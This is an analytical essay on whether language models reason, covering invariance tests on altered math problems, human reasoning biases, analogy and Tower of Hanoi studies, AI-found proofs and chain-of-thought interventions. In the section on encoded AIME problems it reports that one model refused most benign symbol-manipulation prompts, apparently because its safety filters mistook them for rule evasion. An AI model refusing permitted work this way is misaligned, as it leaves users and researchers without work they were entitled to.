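Part of the disagreement is about breadth. A calculator can't solve a word problem, or even a sum written out in words. It also doesn't choose its method. A child solving the kiwi problem has to decide to double Friday's number and add the three days together, but a calculator's user makes that decision for it. A prover does choose which premises to combine and when, so it has a better claim to reason, although a person usually has to translate the problem into logic first.

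Both features suggest how to make a pass more informative. A model that is right 95% of the time on mixed problems, where it must work out what to do each time, gives better evidence of reasoning than a device that is always right on problems that all need the same routine.

### Consistent, and consistently wrong

*Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings* starts from the claim that true reasoning requires invariance across isomorphic problems. In this 2026 paper, Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues tested six models on altered versions of GSM8K and MATH problems, then trained two of the models to see whether they could learn this invariance.

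Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) created the altered problems in *ReasonAgain*. They had GPT-4o turn each problem into a short Python program with the numbers as inputs, and kept the program only if it gave the right answer for the original numbers. GPT-4o then proposed new numbers and rewrote the question to match, and the researchers used the program's output as the correct answer. This left 1,121 GSM8K problems and 268 MATH problems, each with several variants.

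Zhou and colleagues asked the models to solve the problems in two ways, by writing out the steps in words and by writing a program. Running a program prevents arithmetic slips, so they expected this method to isolate mistakes in setting up the problem. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the originals and then the variants, and the drop in percentage points for MATH.

| Model | GSM8K, in words | GSM8K, by program | MATH drop, in words | MATH drop, by program |
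|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.9 → 72.5 | 88.9 → 75.7 | 32.2 | 22.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.9 → 44.6 | 57.6 → 49.2 | 12.4 | 6.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.0 → 81.1 | 97.0 → 83.5 | 28.4 | 23.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 93.7 → 69.0 | 70.0 → 55.9 | 44.6 | 10.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.3 → 72.6 | 94.6 → 80.1 | 28.2 | 29.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 97.0 → 73.8 | 96.8 → 77.0 | 31.9 | 29.8 |

The paper's "all-variants accuracy" is the average accuracy over the variants, so a model can score well without getting every variant of a problem right.

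These drops are much larger than the 2.4 points that newer models lost, on average, on the Apple team's new names and numbers, probably partly because some variants are faulty. Three people checked a sample for Yu and colleagues and found errors in 8 of 100 GSM8K cases and 17 of 100 MATH cases. A program that gives the right answer for the original numbers can still be wrong for new ones. For the kiwi problem, "Friday plus Saturday plus 88" gives 190, so it would pass the check. With 45 kiwis on Friday, it gives 191, and a model that correctly answers 193 is marked wrong.

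If 8% of the GSM8K labels and 17% of the MATH labels are wrong, a perfect solver would score about 92% and 83% on the variants. Wrong labels could then account for nearly half of Llama 4 Maverick's drop on GSM8K and more than half on MATH. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the error rates but say, without giving figures, that filtering out the noisy examples changes the drops only modestly. Yu and colleagues argue that the models score well below what wrong labels alone would allow, which is a good reason to think that *some* of the drop is real.

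Rounding also affects scores. If Oliver packs 190 kiwis into boxes of ten, division gives the right answer, 19 boxes. With 193 kiwis he needs 20 boxes, but a program that only divides gives 19.3. When Zhou and colleagues rounded answers automatically, the accuracy of the two smallest models on the GSM8K variants rose by between 5.7 and 8.5 points. Failing to round up is a mistake, but a narrow one, and some of these cases may overlap with the faulty labels.

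They also limited each answer to 512 tokens, or 2,048 for the models trained to reason at length, and don't report how many answers were cut off. Reasoning models often write more than 2,048 tokens, and an answer that stops halfway counts as wrong. This makes it hard to interpret the finding that the reasoning models lost more accuracy on GSM8K in words than the others did.

In the second part of the study, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on GSM8K problems paired with correct programs. One version kept the problems as written, and the other replaced names and numbers with labelled blanks such as `alice_books`. The two versions had almost the same effect. The table shows Llama's results on GSM8K by program, before and after training with blanks. A family is a problem and its variants.

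| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on originals | 83.6% | 88.2% |
| Accuracy on variants | 69.2% | 74.6% |
| Gap, in points | 14.4 | 13.7 |
| Families with every version right | 33% | 57% |
| Families with every version wrong, after rounding | 2% | 4% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models "learn to fail the same way", becoming consistent without becoming correct, because the gap hardly changed and the number of families in which Llama got every version wrong rose from 20 to 48. But the fourth row of the table, derived from their accuracy figures and error counts, shows that Llama went from solving every version of about 370 problems to solving every version of about 640. That is a large improvement by the strict criterion, which requires a correct answer every time, and a gap between two averages cannot show it.

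Their other conclusion is better supported. What the models learned was tied to one kind of problem and one way of answering. The training did not carry over to MATH, where Llama solved every version of about 43% of the problems before training and 41 to 44% afterwards. It also did not systematically help when the models solved GSM8K problems in words.

### The schoolboy who wrote down the carries

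Research on children's arithmetic offers a more favourable interpretation of consistent failure. Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, describe a boy who was following a rule in his arithmetic, though his teacher thought for much of a school year that his answers were random. Whenever a column came to ten or more, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and forgot the other one. Asked to add 2,975 and 1,828 miles, he answered 3,191 instead of 4,803. 5 + 8 = 13 gave him 1, 7 + 2 gave 9, 9 + 8 = 17 gave 1, and 2 + 1 gave 3. He made the same mistake in multiplication, writing 4 for 8 × 6 = 48.

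Brown and colleagues concluded that pupils are very good at following procedures but often follow the wrong ones. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) call these wrong procedures "bugs" and distinguish them from slips, in which someone does something they did not intend. To count as a bug, a suspected procedure must predict the digits of a pupil's wrong answers across a whole test. Brown and VanLehn explain many bugs as repairs, in which a child who has forgotten a step gets stuck and, unlike a typical computer program, invents a way to carry on. In *Automatic Diagnosis of Students' Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics*, Feldman, Cho and colleagues (2018) found clear systematic mistakes in 13% of the answers from about 300 pupils, and their system reproduced 86% of those by inferring the faulty procedure.

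A model that fails every version of a problem in the same way may likewise be applying the wrong rule exactly. On Lawrence and Maasch's account, that would still be reasoning. However, Zhou and colleagues count a family as a consistent failure if all the answers are wrong, even if each is wrong for a different reason. In the 20 such failures they read, the model sometimes repeated a single error and sometimes switched between a few. Since the models wrote programs, one could apply Brown and VanLehn's standard directly by running the faulty program from the original problem on each variant's numbers and checking whether it predicts the model's wrong answers.

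Even a perfect match would only show that the model was following some procedure, which could be a template or a rule like the boy's about carrying. Such consistency is evidence against guessing, but it doesn't show how the system came to use that procedure for that problem.

### Training to the test

Once someone publishes a way of generating altered problems, a developer can train a model on a million of them. The model may then learn enough templates to pass tests that change a problem's structure as often as a general procedure would, so we can no longer tell from a pass which of the two it uses. This can also happen without any intention to cheat, if altered problems contaminate the training data.

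Invariance can be real even when engineers put it there on purpose, as they do in a calculator. Children also get theirs through practice. VanLehn (1985), in *Arithmetic Procedures are Induced from Examples*, argued against the popular idea that pupils learn arithmetic by understanding the teacher's explanation. If a rule learned from examples didn't count as a real rule, most people's method of long addition wouldn't count either.

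The Apple team's definition requires a novel goal, so whether a system is reasoning depends partly on what it has done before. Oddly, this implies that a pupil who practises enough sums of one type stops reasoning about them, even if every step stays the same. It seems better to say that practice makes a correct answer weaker *evidence* of reasoning, because it makes other explanations for the answer more likely.

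The further a trained invariance extends, the more real it is. A rule about trains that mentions no names doesn't depend on names, even if the model learned to write such rules by training on Helff and colleagues' renaming test. In other cases the gain was clearly narrow. Phi-3.5 trained on problems with one extra clause got worse at problems with two, and Llama's gains with GSM8K programs did not improve its performance on MATH.

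Testers can restore some of the lost diagnostic value by withholding a whole type of change, such as reversed questions, until training is finished. Using new numbers from the same published generator is not enough, because the model has already trained on problems like those.

### Are a model's invariances only statistical?

Højer argues that no result of this sort would show that language models reason. A model has a finite vocabulary and can take in only a limited amount of text, so we can describe it as a Markov process, in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the text currently in its context. The training objective doesn't require the model to treat logically equivalent inputs alike. If it does treat them alike, Højer concludes, this consistency reflects regularities in the data, not a logical mechanism, and is not guaranteed.

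The Markov description is accurate, but it applies to too many things. A calculator is also a finite device whose next state depends on its present one. Block argued that an intelligent being could have senses that register only finitely many different inputs in a given time, and that human memory is finite. So we could describe a person in much the same way, by giving a probability for each possible response to each possible history, and this would not show that people don't reason.

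The description also leaves out how the system computes the probabilities. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a text of 1,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. No model stores a row of probabilities for each, so Levesque's argument applies here too, and the model must use some much more compact method. Højer acknowledges that the model represents the probabilities only implicitly. Calling the system a Markov process doesn't settle the question at issue, which is whether the compact method includes anything like a rule.

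The point about training is stronger, because predicting text does not directly reward logical consistency. But a general rule may fit the data efficiently. For example, Du and colleagues' small model learned to add new pairs of numbers even though some of its training answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can also reward correct answers, or an invariance itself, as Helff and colleagues' renaming checker did.

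Højer is right that nothing guarantees a language model's invariance. A calculator's circuits guarantee its invariance for numbers that fit on the display, but a language model may fail on the next wording for no obvious reason. That matters a great deal to anyone who relies on the model, but unless reasoning has to be infallible, it doesn't count against the claim that the model reasons.

However, the word "statistical" implies a testable claim. If a model's invariance only reflects common patterns in its training data, it should weaken as problems become less like that data. If the model has learned a rule, its accuracy should fall less, apart from the errors that accumulate over more steps. Højer proposes training small models on artificial data whose logical structure the experimenter controls, so that the experimenter could measure how far each problem is from anything in the training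 data.

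## Can a system reason and still fail invariance tests?

Block's machine would pass an invariance test without reasoning. The opposite error is a false fail, in which a system reasons but fails the test. People are the obvious place to look for false fails, because almost everyone agrees that people reason, and psychologists have spent decades testing whether rewording questions changes people's answers.

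### People change their answers too

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the certain option. Other students read the same options described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently in the other group. These choices violate what decision theorists call description invariance, the principle that a choice should not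 depend on how the outcomes are described.

People also fail such tests in logic. In one version of a task devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Griggs and Cox (1982), in *The Elusive Thematic-Materials Effect in Wason's Selection Task*, found that none of their 40 students solved an abstract version like this one, but 29 succeeded when the cards described drinkers and the rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 19.

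One could object that the two versions are not isomorphic. With the letters, people have to judge whether a rule is true, while with the drinkers, they are given the rule and have to find who might be breaking it. That may explain some of the difference in results. Defenders of language models make the same kind of objection to perturbation tests, so anyone who accepts it for people should be willing to consider it for models.

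In *On the Conflict Between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) asked participants whether conclusions followed from premises. The table shows how often participants accepted the conclusion.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

The believability of a conclusion should have made no difference, but on average it changed the acceptance rate by 47 percentage points. Validity changed it by 32 points, so these people were also responding to the logic of the arguments.

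Grzankowski and colleagues also discuss the Moses illusion. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people readily answer "two", although Noah built the Ark. Early or small language models often gave the same answer. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that models' failures on the altered surgeon riddle similarly happen because a familiar question calls up a learned answer too quickly.

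Taken literally, the strict criterion implies that a student who solves the beer problem and fails the card problem was not reasoning about either. A defender could say that people use rough heuristics in these experiments and reason elsewhere. That is plausible for the wrong answers, but the criterion also disqualifies the right ones, because it requires success on every variant. The defender could instead narrow the class of problems to rules about drinking, but anyone can pass if we narrow the class after every failure.

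### Fifty variants and a 2% error rate

Even someone with no biases makes slips. Suppose a solver makes a careless mistake on 2% of problems, independently. The chance of getting all 50 variants of a problem right is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36.

To get all 50 forms right 95% of the time, the solver could make only about one mistake in a thousand problems. People in the InvariantBench study were fully consistent across four forms of a problem more than 98% of the time. At the error rate that 98% implies, they would get all 50 forms right only about 78% of the time.

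A tester can allow for slips by requiring a high average instead of perfection. This does not help with biases, because they push answers in a predictable direction. The tester can tell the two apart by rerunning the same wording, as Liu and colleagues did with their logic puzzles, because only a bias depends on which wording the solver sees.

### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, what the speaker does when tired, distracted or short of memory. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define the terms to apply to machines. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task. Competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without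 competence, and an anxious student can fail despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf complain that language model researchers almost always use the distinction to explain away successes and hardly ever to explain failures.

Millière and Rathkopf describe three causes of failure that do not reflect a lack of competence. The most familiar is an auxiliary demand, which is something a test requires in addition to the ability it is meant to measure. To find out whether a model knows that verbs agree with their subjects, a researcher could show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which is the better sentence, or could compare the probabilities the model gives the two sentences. Hu and Frank, whose experiment Millière and Rathkopf describe, found that the second method often gave better results. A model can favour the grammatical sentence without being able to answer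 a question about grammar.

Another cause is too little computation. One experimental model can repeat an internal step as many times as the user chooses before it answers. In one test question, someone using glow sticks in mason jars had to get larger jars because something was too big, and the model had to identify whether that was the jars or the glow sticks. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", but after more it correctly favoured "glow sticks". Finally, one process inside a model can interfere with another. Small networks trained on a type of addition sometimes learned a general method but kept making mistakes until further training removed the answers they had memorised.

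Comparisons with people can hide these demands. In one study, people outperformed models on sentences with clauses nested inside clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback for the task. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did at least as well as the people. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes a related mistake, judging other minds against an inflated picture of human ability, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner named "anthropofabulation". Someone makes this mistake if they dismiss people's errors as lapses in performance but treat every error by a model as a lack of competence.

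The distinction is now fairly standard. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states that a single success or failure does not prove whether a model has a capacity. But the distinction can also be used to excuse any failure, because even if a model fails fifty variants, someone can always propose an auxiliary demand for each. Such a proposal counts as an explanation only if it predicts that the model will succeed when testers remove the demand and change nothing else.

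### Does failure show that the ability is missing?

Grzankowski and colleagues call the argument from failed variants the "robustness strategy". They give the example of a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests. The tutor begins to suspect that the student cheated or memorised reused questions. Similarly, when a model fails a task that some ability should be enough to solve, we should become less confident that it has that ability.

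They accept that such arguments can be informative, but identify three difficulties. One is that a model may have the ability and still fail for another reason. Models have trouble counting the letter *r* in "strawberry", perhaps because they receive the word as three chunks, "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters. That is a problem with the input more than with counting. Similarly, people often judge that two things together are more probable than one of them alone. Psychologists conclude that people use a different heuristic in certain contexts, not that they cannot reason about probability at all.

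Another difficulty is deciding how new a problem must be to count as a test of reasoning. The beer version of the card task suggests that people also depend on prior exposure. A critic who expects models to handle more novelty than people can needs to justify the difference.

It is also hard to decide how narrowly to define reasoning. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs. If we defined belief to include that discomfort, a system without it would have no beliefs, however well it tracked the facts. On a very loose definition, a chess program would have beliefs. Similarly, if we define reasoning to include the ability to ignore irrelevant wording, then a system that fails on reworded problems lacks reasoning by definition, and so do most people.

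The best answer to these arguments relies on patterns of failure. Suppose a model can do each part of a task separately, fails when the parts are combined, and keeps failing after testers give it more time, clearer instructions and a calculator. Suppose also that its wrong answers are the ones a particular shortcut would produce, and that people who take the same test under the same conditions do well. The shortcut then explains the model's successes as well as its failures. The model could still have a hidden ability to reason about these problems, but that ability would explain nothing further. Grzankowski and colleagues themselves allow that a sufficiently catastrophic pattern of errors would be strong evidence that a model lacks the ability. The dispute is therefore about how many actual experiments meet this standard.

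### When the test is to decode the question

Golikov and colleagues designed their 13 encodings to leave the mathematics unchanged. They confirmed that each encoding is reversible with programs that restore the original text, and nearly every prompt that needs decoding explains how to decode it. One encoding writes the problem in a grid, running left to right along the first row and right to left along the next. Another alternates the letters of two problems, and the model must solve only the first. The mildest inserts "not not" before adjectives and numbers. They tested eight models on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME.

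| Model | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% |
| Nemotron-7B | 53% |

The drops mentioned earlier for Claude and Nemotron-7B are nearly the same size but have different causes. Golikov and colleagues report that Claude's drop came from refusing most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. They suggest that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules, though they did not test this. A refusal is a fault in a product, but it doesn't show whether the model could have solved the problem.

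To get an encoded problem right, a model has to attempt it, decode it, and then solve it:

P(correct) = P(attempts) × P(decodes, if it attempts) × P(solves, if it decodes).

Suppose a model solves 90% of problems when it has the plain text. If it attempts half of the encoded problems and decodes 95% of those, it will solve about 43% of the full set. It would get the same score if it attempted every problem but decoded only 47.5% of them. Only a fall in the 90% solve rate would suggest that the mathematical reasoning had failed.

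Much of the open models' trouble seems to have been with decoding. Qwen3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 got nothing right on encodings that scattered the letters of words, probably because models process text in chunks. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 99% on the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along rows, scored 65% on the same problems when it ran up and down columns. Golikov and colleagues call the encodings trivial for a person with pen and paper. The rules may be, but decoding a long problem written in columns takes patience, and few people would call it a test of mathematical reasoning.

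Golikov and colleagues also counted an answer as wrong if it reached the limit of about 32,000 tokens. When the text ran around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B wrote 27,000 tokens on average and got no answers right. That average is close to the limit, so some of its answers were probably cut off. Golikov and colleagues interpret the long answers as unproductive loops, and they may also be right.

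They then ran a test with no decoding. They put several ordinary competition problems in one prompt, asked the model to solve them in order, and scored only the last. All the open models did worse as the number of earlier problems grew, while the closed models were more resilient. In the middle and later layers of the open models they examined, 10 to 16.5% of the attention, the weight a model gives to earlier text, went to problems it had already finished. The drop is useful evidence about performance, but it can't show that a model lacks the ability to solve the final problem, because the model solved that same problem more often when it appeared alone.

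### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on several kinds of analogy. For example, if "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", what should "i j k l" change to? Most people answer "i j k m", replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet.

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, suspected that GPT-3 was reciting, so they tested it on altered alphabets. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this more systematically. They moved between 2 and 20 letters to new places, or replaced the letters with other symbols, and gave the new order in the prompt. On the simplest problems, 263 people averaged 75% across all the alphabets, and their accuracy stayed fairly constant. GPT-3 averaged 49% and GPT-4 45%, and the accuracy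 of both dropped sharply on the altered alphabets. On harder problems, people and models both did badly with every alphabet.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the new alphabets required counting. They argued that a model has to work out each letter's position to tell which letter follows which in "x y l k w b f z t n", and language models were known to count badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it used the code to find the positions, and its accuracy rose to about human level. It also usually explained the rule correctly.

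Lewis and Mitchell answered that nobody needs to know that *t* is the ninth letter in this alphabet to see that *n* comes next. They had also checked that the models understood the new alphabets by asking for the letter after a given one, and GPT-4 was always right, even when the letters had moved. Millière and Rathkopf side more with Webb and colleagues. They note that people also have to keep track of how many steps separate two letters, but can look back at the alphabet as often as they like.

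The experiment with code does not settle whether counting was the problem, because Webb and colleagues changed more than one thing. They told the version of GPT-4 without code to give only an answer, while the version with code usually wrote out a long chain of thought, which might have helped even without any counting. Either way, the result is good evidence that the earlier failures did not come from an inability to solve these analogies, since the model could solve them when it was able to write out its steps and run code.

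Counting explains Lewis and Mitchell's other results less easily. In one task, solvers fill a blank in a three-by-three grid of digits. When the blank moved from its usual place in the bottom right corner, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could locate the blank in all nine positions. When the blank is at the end, a model can fill it by continuing the sequence, so GPT-4's drop looks more like a shortcut that had stopped working.

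In another task, solvers chose which of two stories was more analogous to a third. GPT-4 got all 18 right when the correct story came first and 13 when it came second, while people scored 78% in both orders. When Lewis and Mitchell reworded the correct story, GPT-4 fell from 86% to 72% and people fell from 78% to 70%. GPT-4's drop could be due to chance, because it was tested on only 18 stories, each in two orders. People's drop is harder to attribute to chance because it is based on 720 answers to each version, and it is the study's clearest failure of invariance under paraphrase.

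Lewis and Mitchell tested models from 2024 or earlier and asked them for immediate answers, so their results are evidence about quick responses. They left chains of thought and models trained for reasoning to later work.

### Do bigger puzzles reveal a limit on reasoning?

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models that write long chains of thought by making puzzles bigger rather than rewording them. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The same short procedure works for any number of discs, but *n* discs take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 discs need 31 moves, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023.

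Reasoning models did well on small puzzles but collapsed on larger ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, they began to fail at 7 or 8 discs. Near that point they also began to write less before answering, although they were well below their output limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help. In a puzzle about getting rival actors and agents across a river, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs, which need only 11 crossings. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, argued from such results that even the newest models could not reason reliably beyond their training data.

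*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by the model Claude Opus, points out that the river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet models had been marked wrong for not solving it. A long list of moves can also exceed a model's output limit, and some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked for a short program that solves the 15-disc Tower of Hanoi, several models succeeded nearly every time, although the number of trials was small.

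Shojaee and colleagues withdrew the impossible river puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi results above 12 discs. But output limits do not explain the collapse at 8 discs. That puzzle takes 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens at Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, and the limit was 64,000. The first wrong move also came at around move 40. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test and found that Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1 again reached the limit of their ability at about 7 or 8 discs, with no answers cut short.

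A constant rate of ordinary slips is not enough to explain the failures on larger puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 5-disc puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. If we take that to mean 95%, it made a mistake on about 0.17% of moves. At the same rate, it would get through the 255 moves of the 8-disc puzzle about 66% of the time. But the 8-disc solutions it tried in its chain of thought were almost never right, so its mistakes must have become more frequent as the puzzle grew. Shojaee and colleagues also removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of tokens, and it still collapsed at 8 discs.

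This is probably the best case in the debate for inferring a limitation from failure. It does not show that the models could not reason about small puzzles, since a 10-disc puzzle is a different problem from a 5-disc one, with far more steps. The models' success at writing programs suggests that they knew the method but could not carry it out at length. However, solutions to the Tower of Hanoi appear all over the internet, so writing the program may have required only recall. The software engineer Sean Goedecke pointed out that the models' familiarity with the method also explains why supplying it made no difference. Shojaee and colleagues replied that supplying the method also made no difference in a less familiar puzzle, in which red and blue checkers swap places.

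Later work has raised the limits without removing them all. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that a Spanish team found models reliably solved large river puzzles once the impossible ones were removed, but still struggled with some of moderate difficulty. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 on nine puzzles, and again reports that performance collapses sharply when solutions get long. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI attributes the failures Apple found to a training quirk and says models from GPT-5.5 onwards no longer have the problem. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati thinks newer models have raised the limit, though unevenly.

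### Proofs that nobody had written

In May 2026, a general-purpose OpenAI model solved a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946: given some number of points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Nine points in a three-by-three grid with unit spacing have 12 such pairs. Erdős showed that large grids, suitably scaled, have many such pairs for their size. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, but the model found arrangements that do. Hulick (2026) reports in *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails* that the result is correct.

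Nan Boyi (2026) reports in a Chinese news article, *OpenAI模型推翻80年的数学经典猜想，引发学界震动*, that the proof uses both algebraic number theory and discrete geometry, two fields that mathematicians rarely combine. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers said he would have recommended it to a leading journal without hesitation. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems and had criticised OpenAI's earlier claims about them, attributed the success partly to persistence with approaches that people would have abandoned. He also stressed that people still took part in the research.

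In July, GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for more than half a century. The conjecture says that in any network of points joined by lines, if no single line holds two parts of the network together, some collection of closed loops uses every line exactly twice. Howlett's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (2026) reports that the mathematician Noga Alon found the proof surprisingly short. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) followed in August. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that by October, an unreleased OpenAI model had produced 372 results that solved open problems or made substantial progress on them, almost all from a single agent given a single prompt.

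Nobody had written these proofs before, so the models could not have recited them. A system that only memorised proofs, or filled in a template for one type of problem, would have failed. The Apple team's own definition of reasoning requires logical steps towards a novel goal, and proving an open conjecture clearly meets it.

We can compare the two kinds of evidence using invented numbers. Suppose a system that reasons fails to decode a column of scrambled text 35% of the time, and one that doesn't reason fails 95% of the time. A failure then cuts the odds that the system reasons to a little over a third of what they were. Suppose also that a system that reasons proves a given open conjecture one time in a hundred, and one that only fills in templates does so one time in a million. One proof then multiplies the odds by 10,000. It would take about nine independent decoding failures to cancel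 that increase, even though most systems that reason would also fail to prove the conjecture.

Sceptics dispute that a rare success shows reasoning. Kambhampati, who praises the unit distance result, suspects that reasoning models work by "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. A model trained on an enormous number of worked solutions might combine pieces of them into something new, and in mathematics the result can be checked. Such a system would fail unpredictably on simple problems but still produce an occasional proof. We also can't tell from published successes how many attempts failed.

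This is a serious hypothesis, but it stretches the meaning of retrieval. Mathematicians also build proofs from techniques they learned from others. If a system selects pieces from distant fields and fits them together so that each step follows from the ones before, calling this retrieval doesn't show that it isn't reasoning. The hypothesis would need to predict which new problems such a system can't solve, and those predictions would have to hold up as systems improve.

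The sceptics have a stronger case on reliability. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that people want a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not they call that reasoning. Melanie Mitchell added that trust requires the right answer for the right reason. A proof found after a hundred failed attempts is still useful, because someone can check it before using it. Someone who asks a model for a drug dose usually gets one answer and no proof to check. The model's sensitivity to wording may matter more to that person than any theorem it has proved.

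## Does examining the process settle what answers cannot?

Two programs can solve every numerical version of the kiwi problem. One doubles Friday's number to get Sunday's and adds up the three days. The other uses the earlier formula, three times Friday's number plus Saturday's. Their totals always agree, so changing the numbers cannot distinguish them, but inspecting the programs as they run would, because only the first computes Sunday's 88.

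If reasoning is a process, a tester should check how its steps depend on one another. Adding ten to the number of kiwis the system computes for Sunday should raise its total by ten, whether the kiwis belong to Oliver or Amina. This applies Woodward's idea of an intervention to an intermediate value.

Researchers can try this with a language model in three ways. They can edit the steps in its chain of thought. They can alter its activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text. They can also ask the model to state its rule, then change the problem in a way that would affect its answer only if it were using that rule.

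### Editing the written steps

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, took correct solutions written by nine openly available models, changed each one partway through, deleted the rest, and let the same model carry on. They made seven kinds of change. Two were meant to be harmless: a correct step written by another model, and a paraphrase of everything so far. Two added noise, in the form of random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The other three were a faulty step, an invented mathematical fact, and the opening of a chain of thought about something else.

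One of the problems asks for a two-digit number such that putting a 5 in front of it gives 12 less than nine times the original number. The answer is 64, because 564 = 9 × 64 − 12. When researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying by nine, a 14-billion-parameter model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the wording of the problem. When they inserted a passage about slavery and the American Constitution, the model wrote that its problem was about a two-digit number.

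They sampled eight continuations after each change and counted the model as robust if at least five were correct. Most models nearly always recovered in mathematics, science and logic. In one comparison, with the changes made 30% of the way through, the recovery rate was 65.3% for the smallest model, 94.0% for a model with 8 billion parameters and 99.3% for QwQ-32B.

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) found much more damage in small models. They gave 13 models the beginning of a worked solution to a GSM8K problem, either correct or with one false equation, and asked them to finish it. Each figure below comes from 100 problems.

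| Model | Correct beginning | Beginning with a false equation |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |
| Average of all 13 | 96% | 78% |

They also tried four other changes. Adding pointless remarks to the solution lowered scores by less than half a point on average, skipping steps by about two points, and attributing a false equation to the problem's author by about three. Changing the units lowered scores by nearly nine points, but some questions ask only how long something will take, so an answer in seconds that they marked wrong may have been right.

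The two studies used different models and problems, and the solutions in *Fragile Thoughts* came from the dataset, not from the models. A model may handle its own working differently from working a user supplies.

### Did the model check the step or ignore it?

In one *Fragile Thoughts* problem, Mark has 14 buttons, receives 42 more and gives away half of the total. In the altered solution, 42 + 14 equals 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o-mini continued from that error and answered 27 instead of 28.

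The answer is wrong, but it follows from 54, so the written step almost certainly influenced it. An answer of 28 would have been harder to interpret. The model might have noticed the mistake and recalculated, or worked out the answer from the question without using the written 54. High accuracy after a corrupted step can therefore mean either that the model checks its steps carefully or that the written steps don't affect its answer.

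*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) draws the same distinction with two idealised causal structures. In one, the computation behind a step influences the later reasoning and, through it, the answer. In the other, the model still writes the step, but the later reasoning and the answer depend mainly on earlier text.

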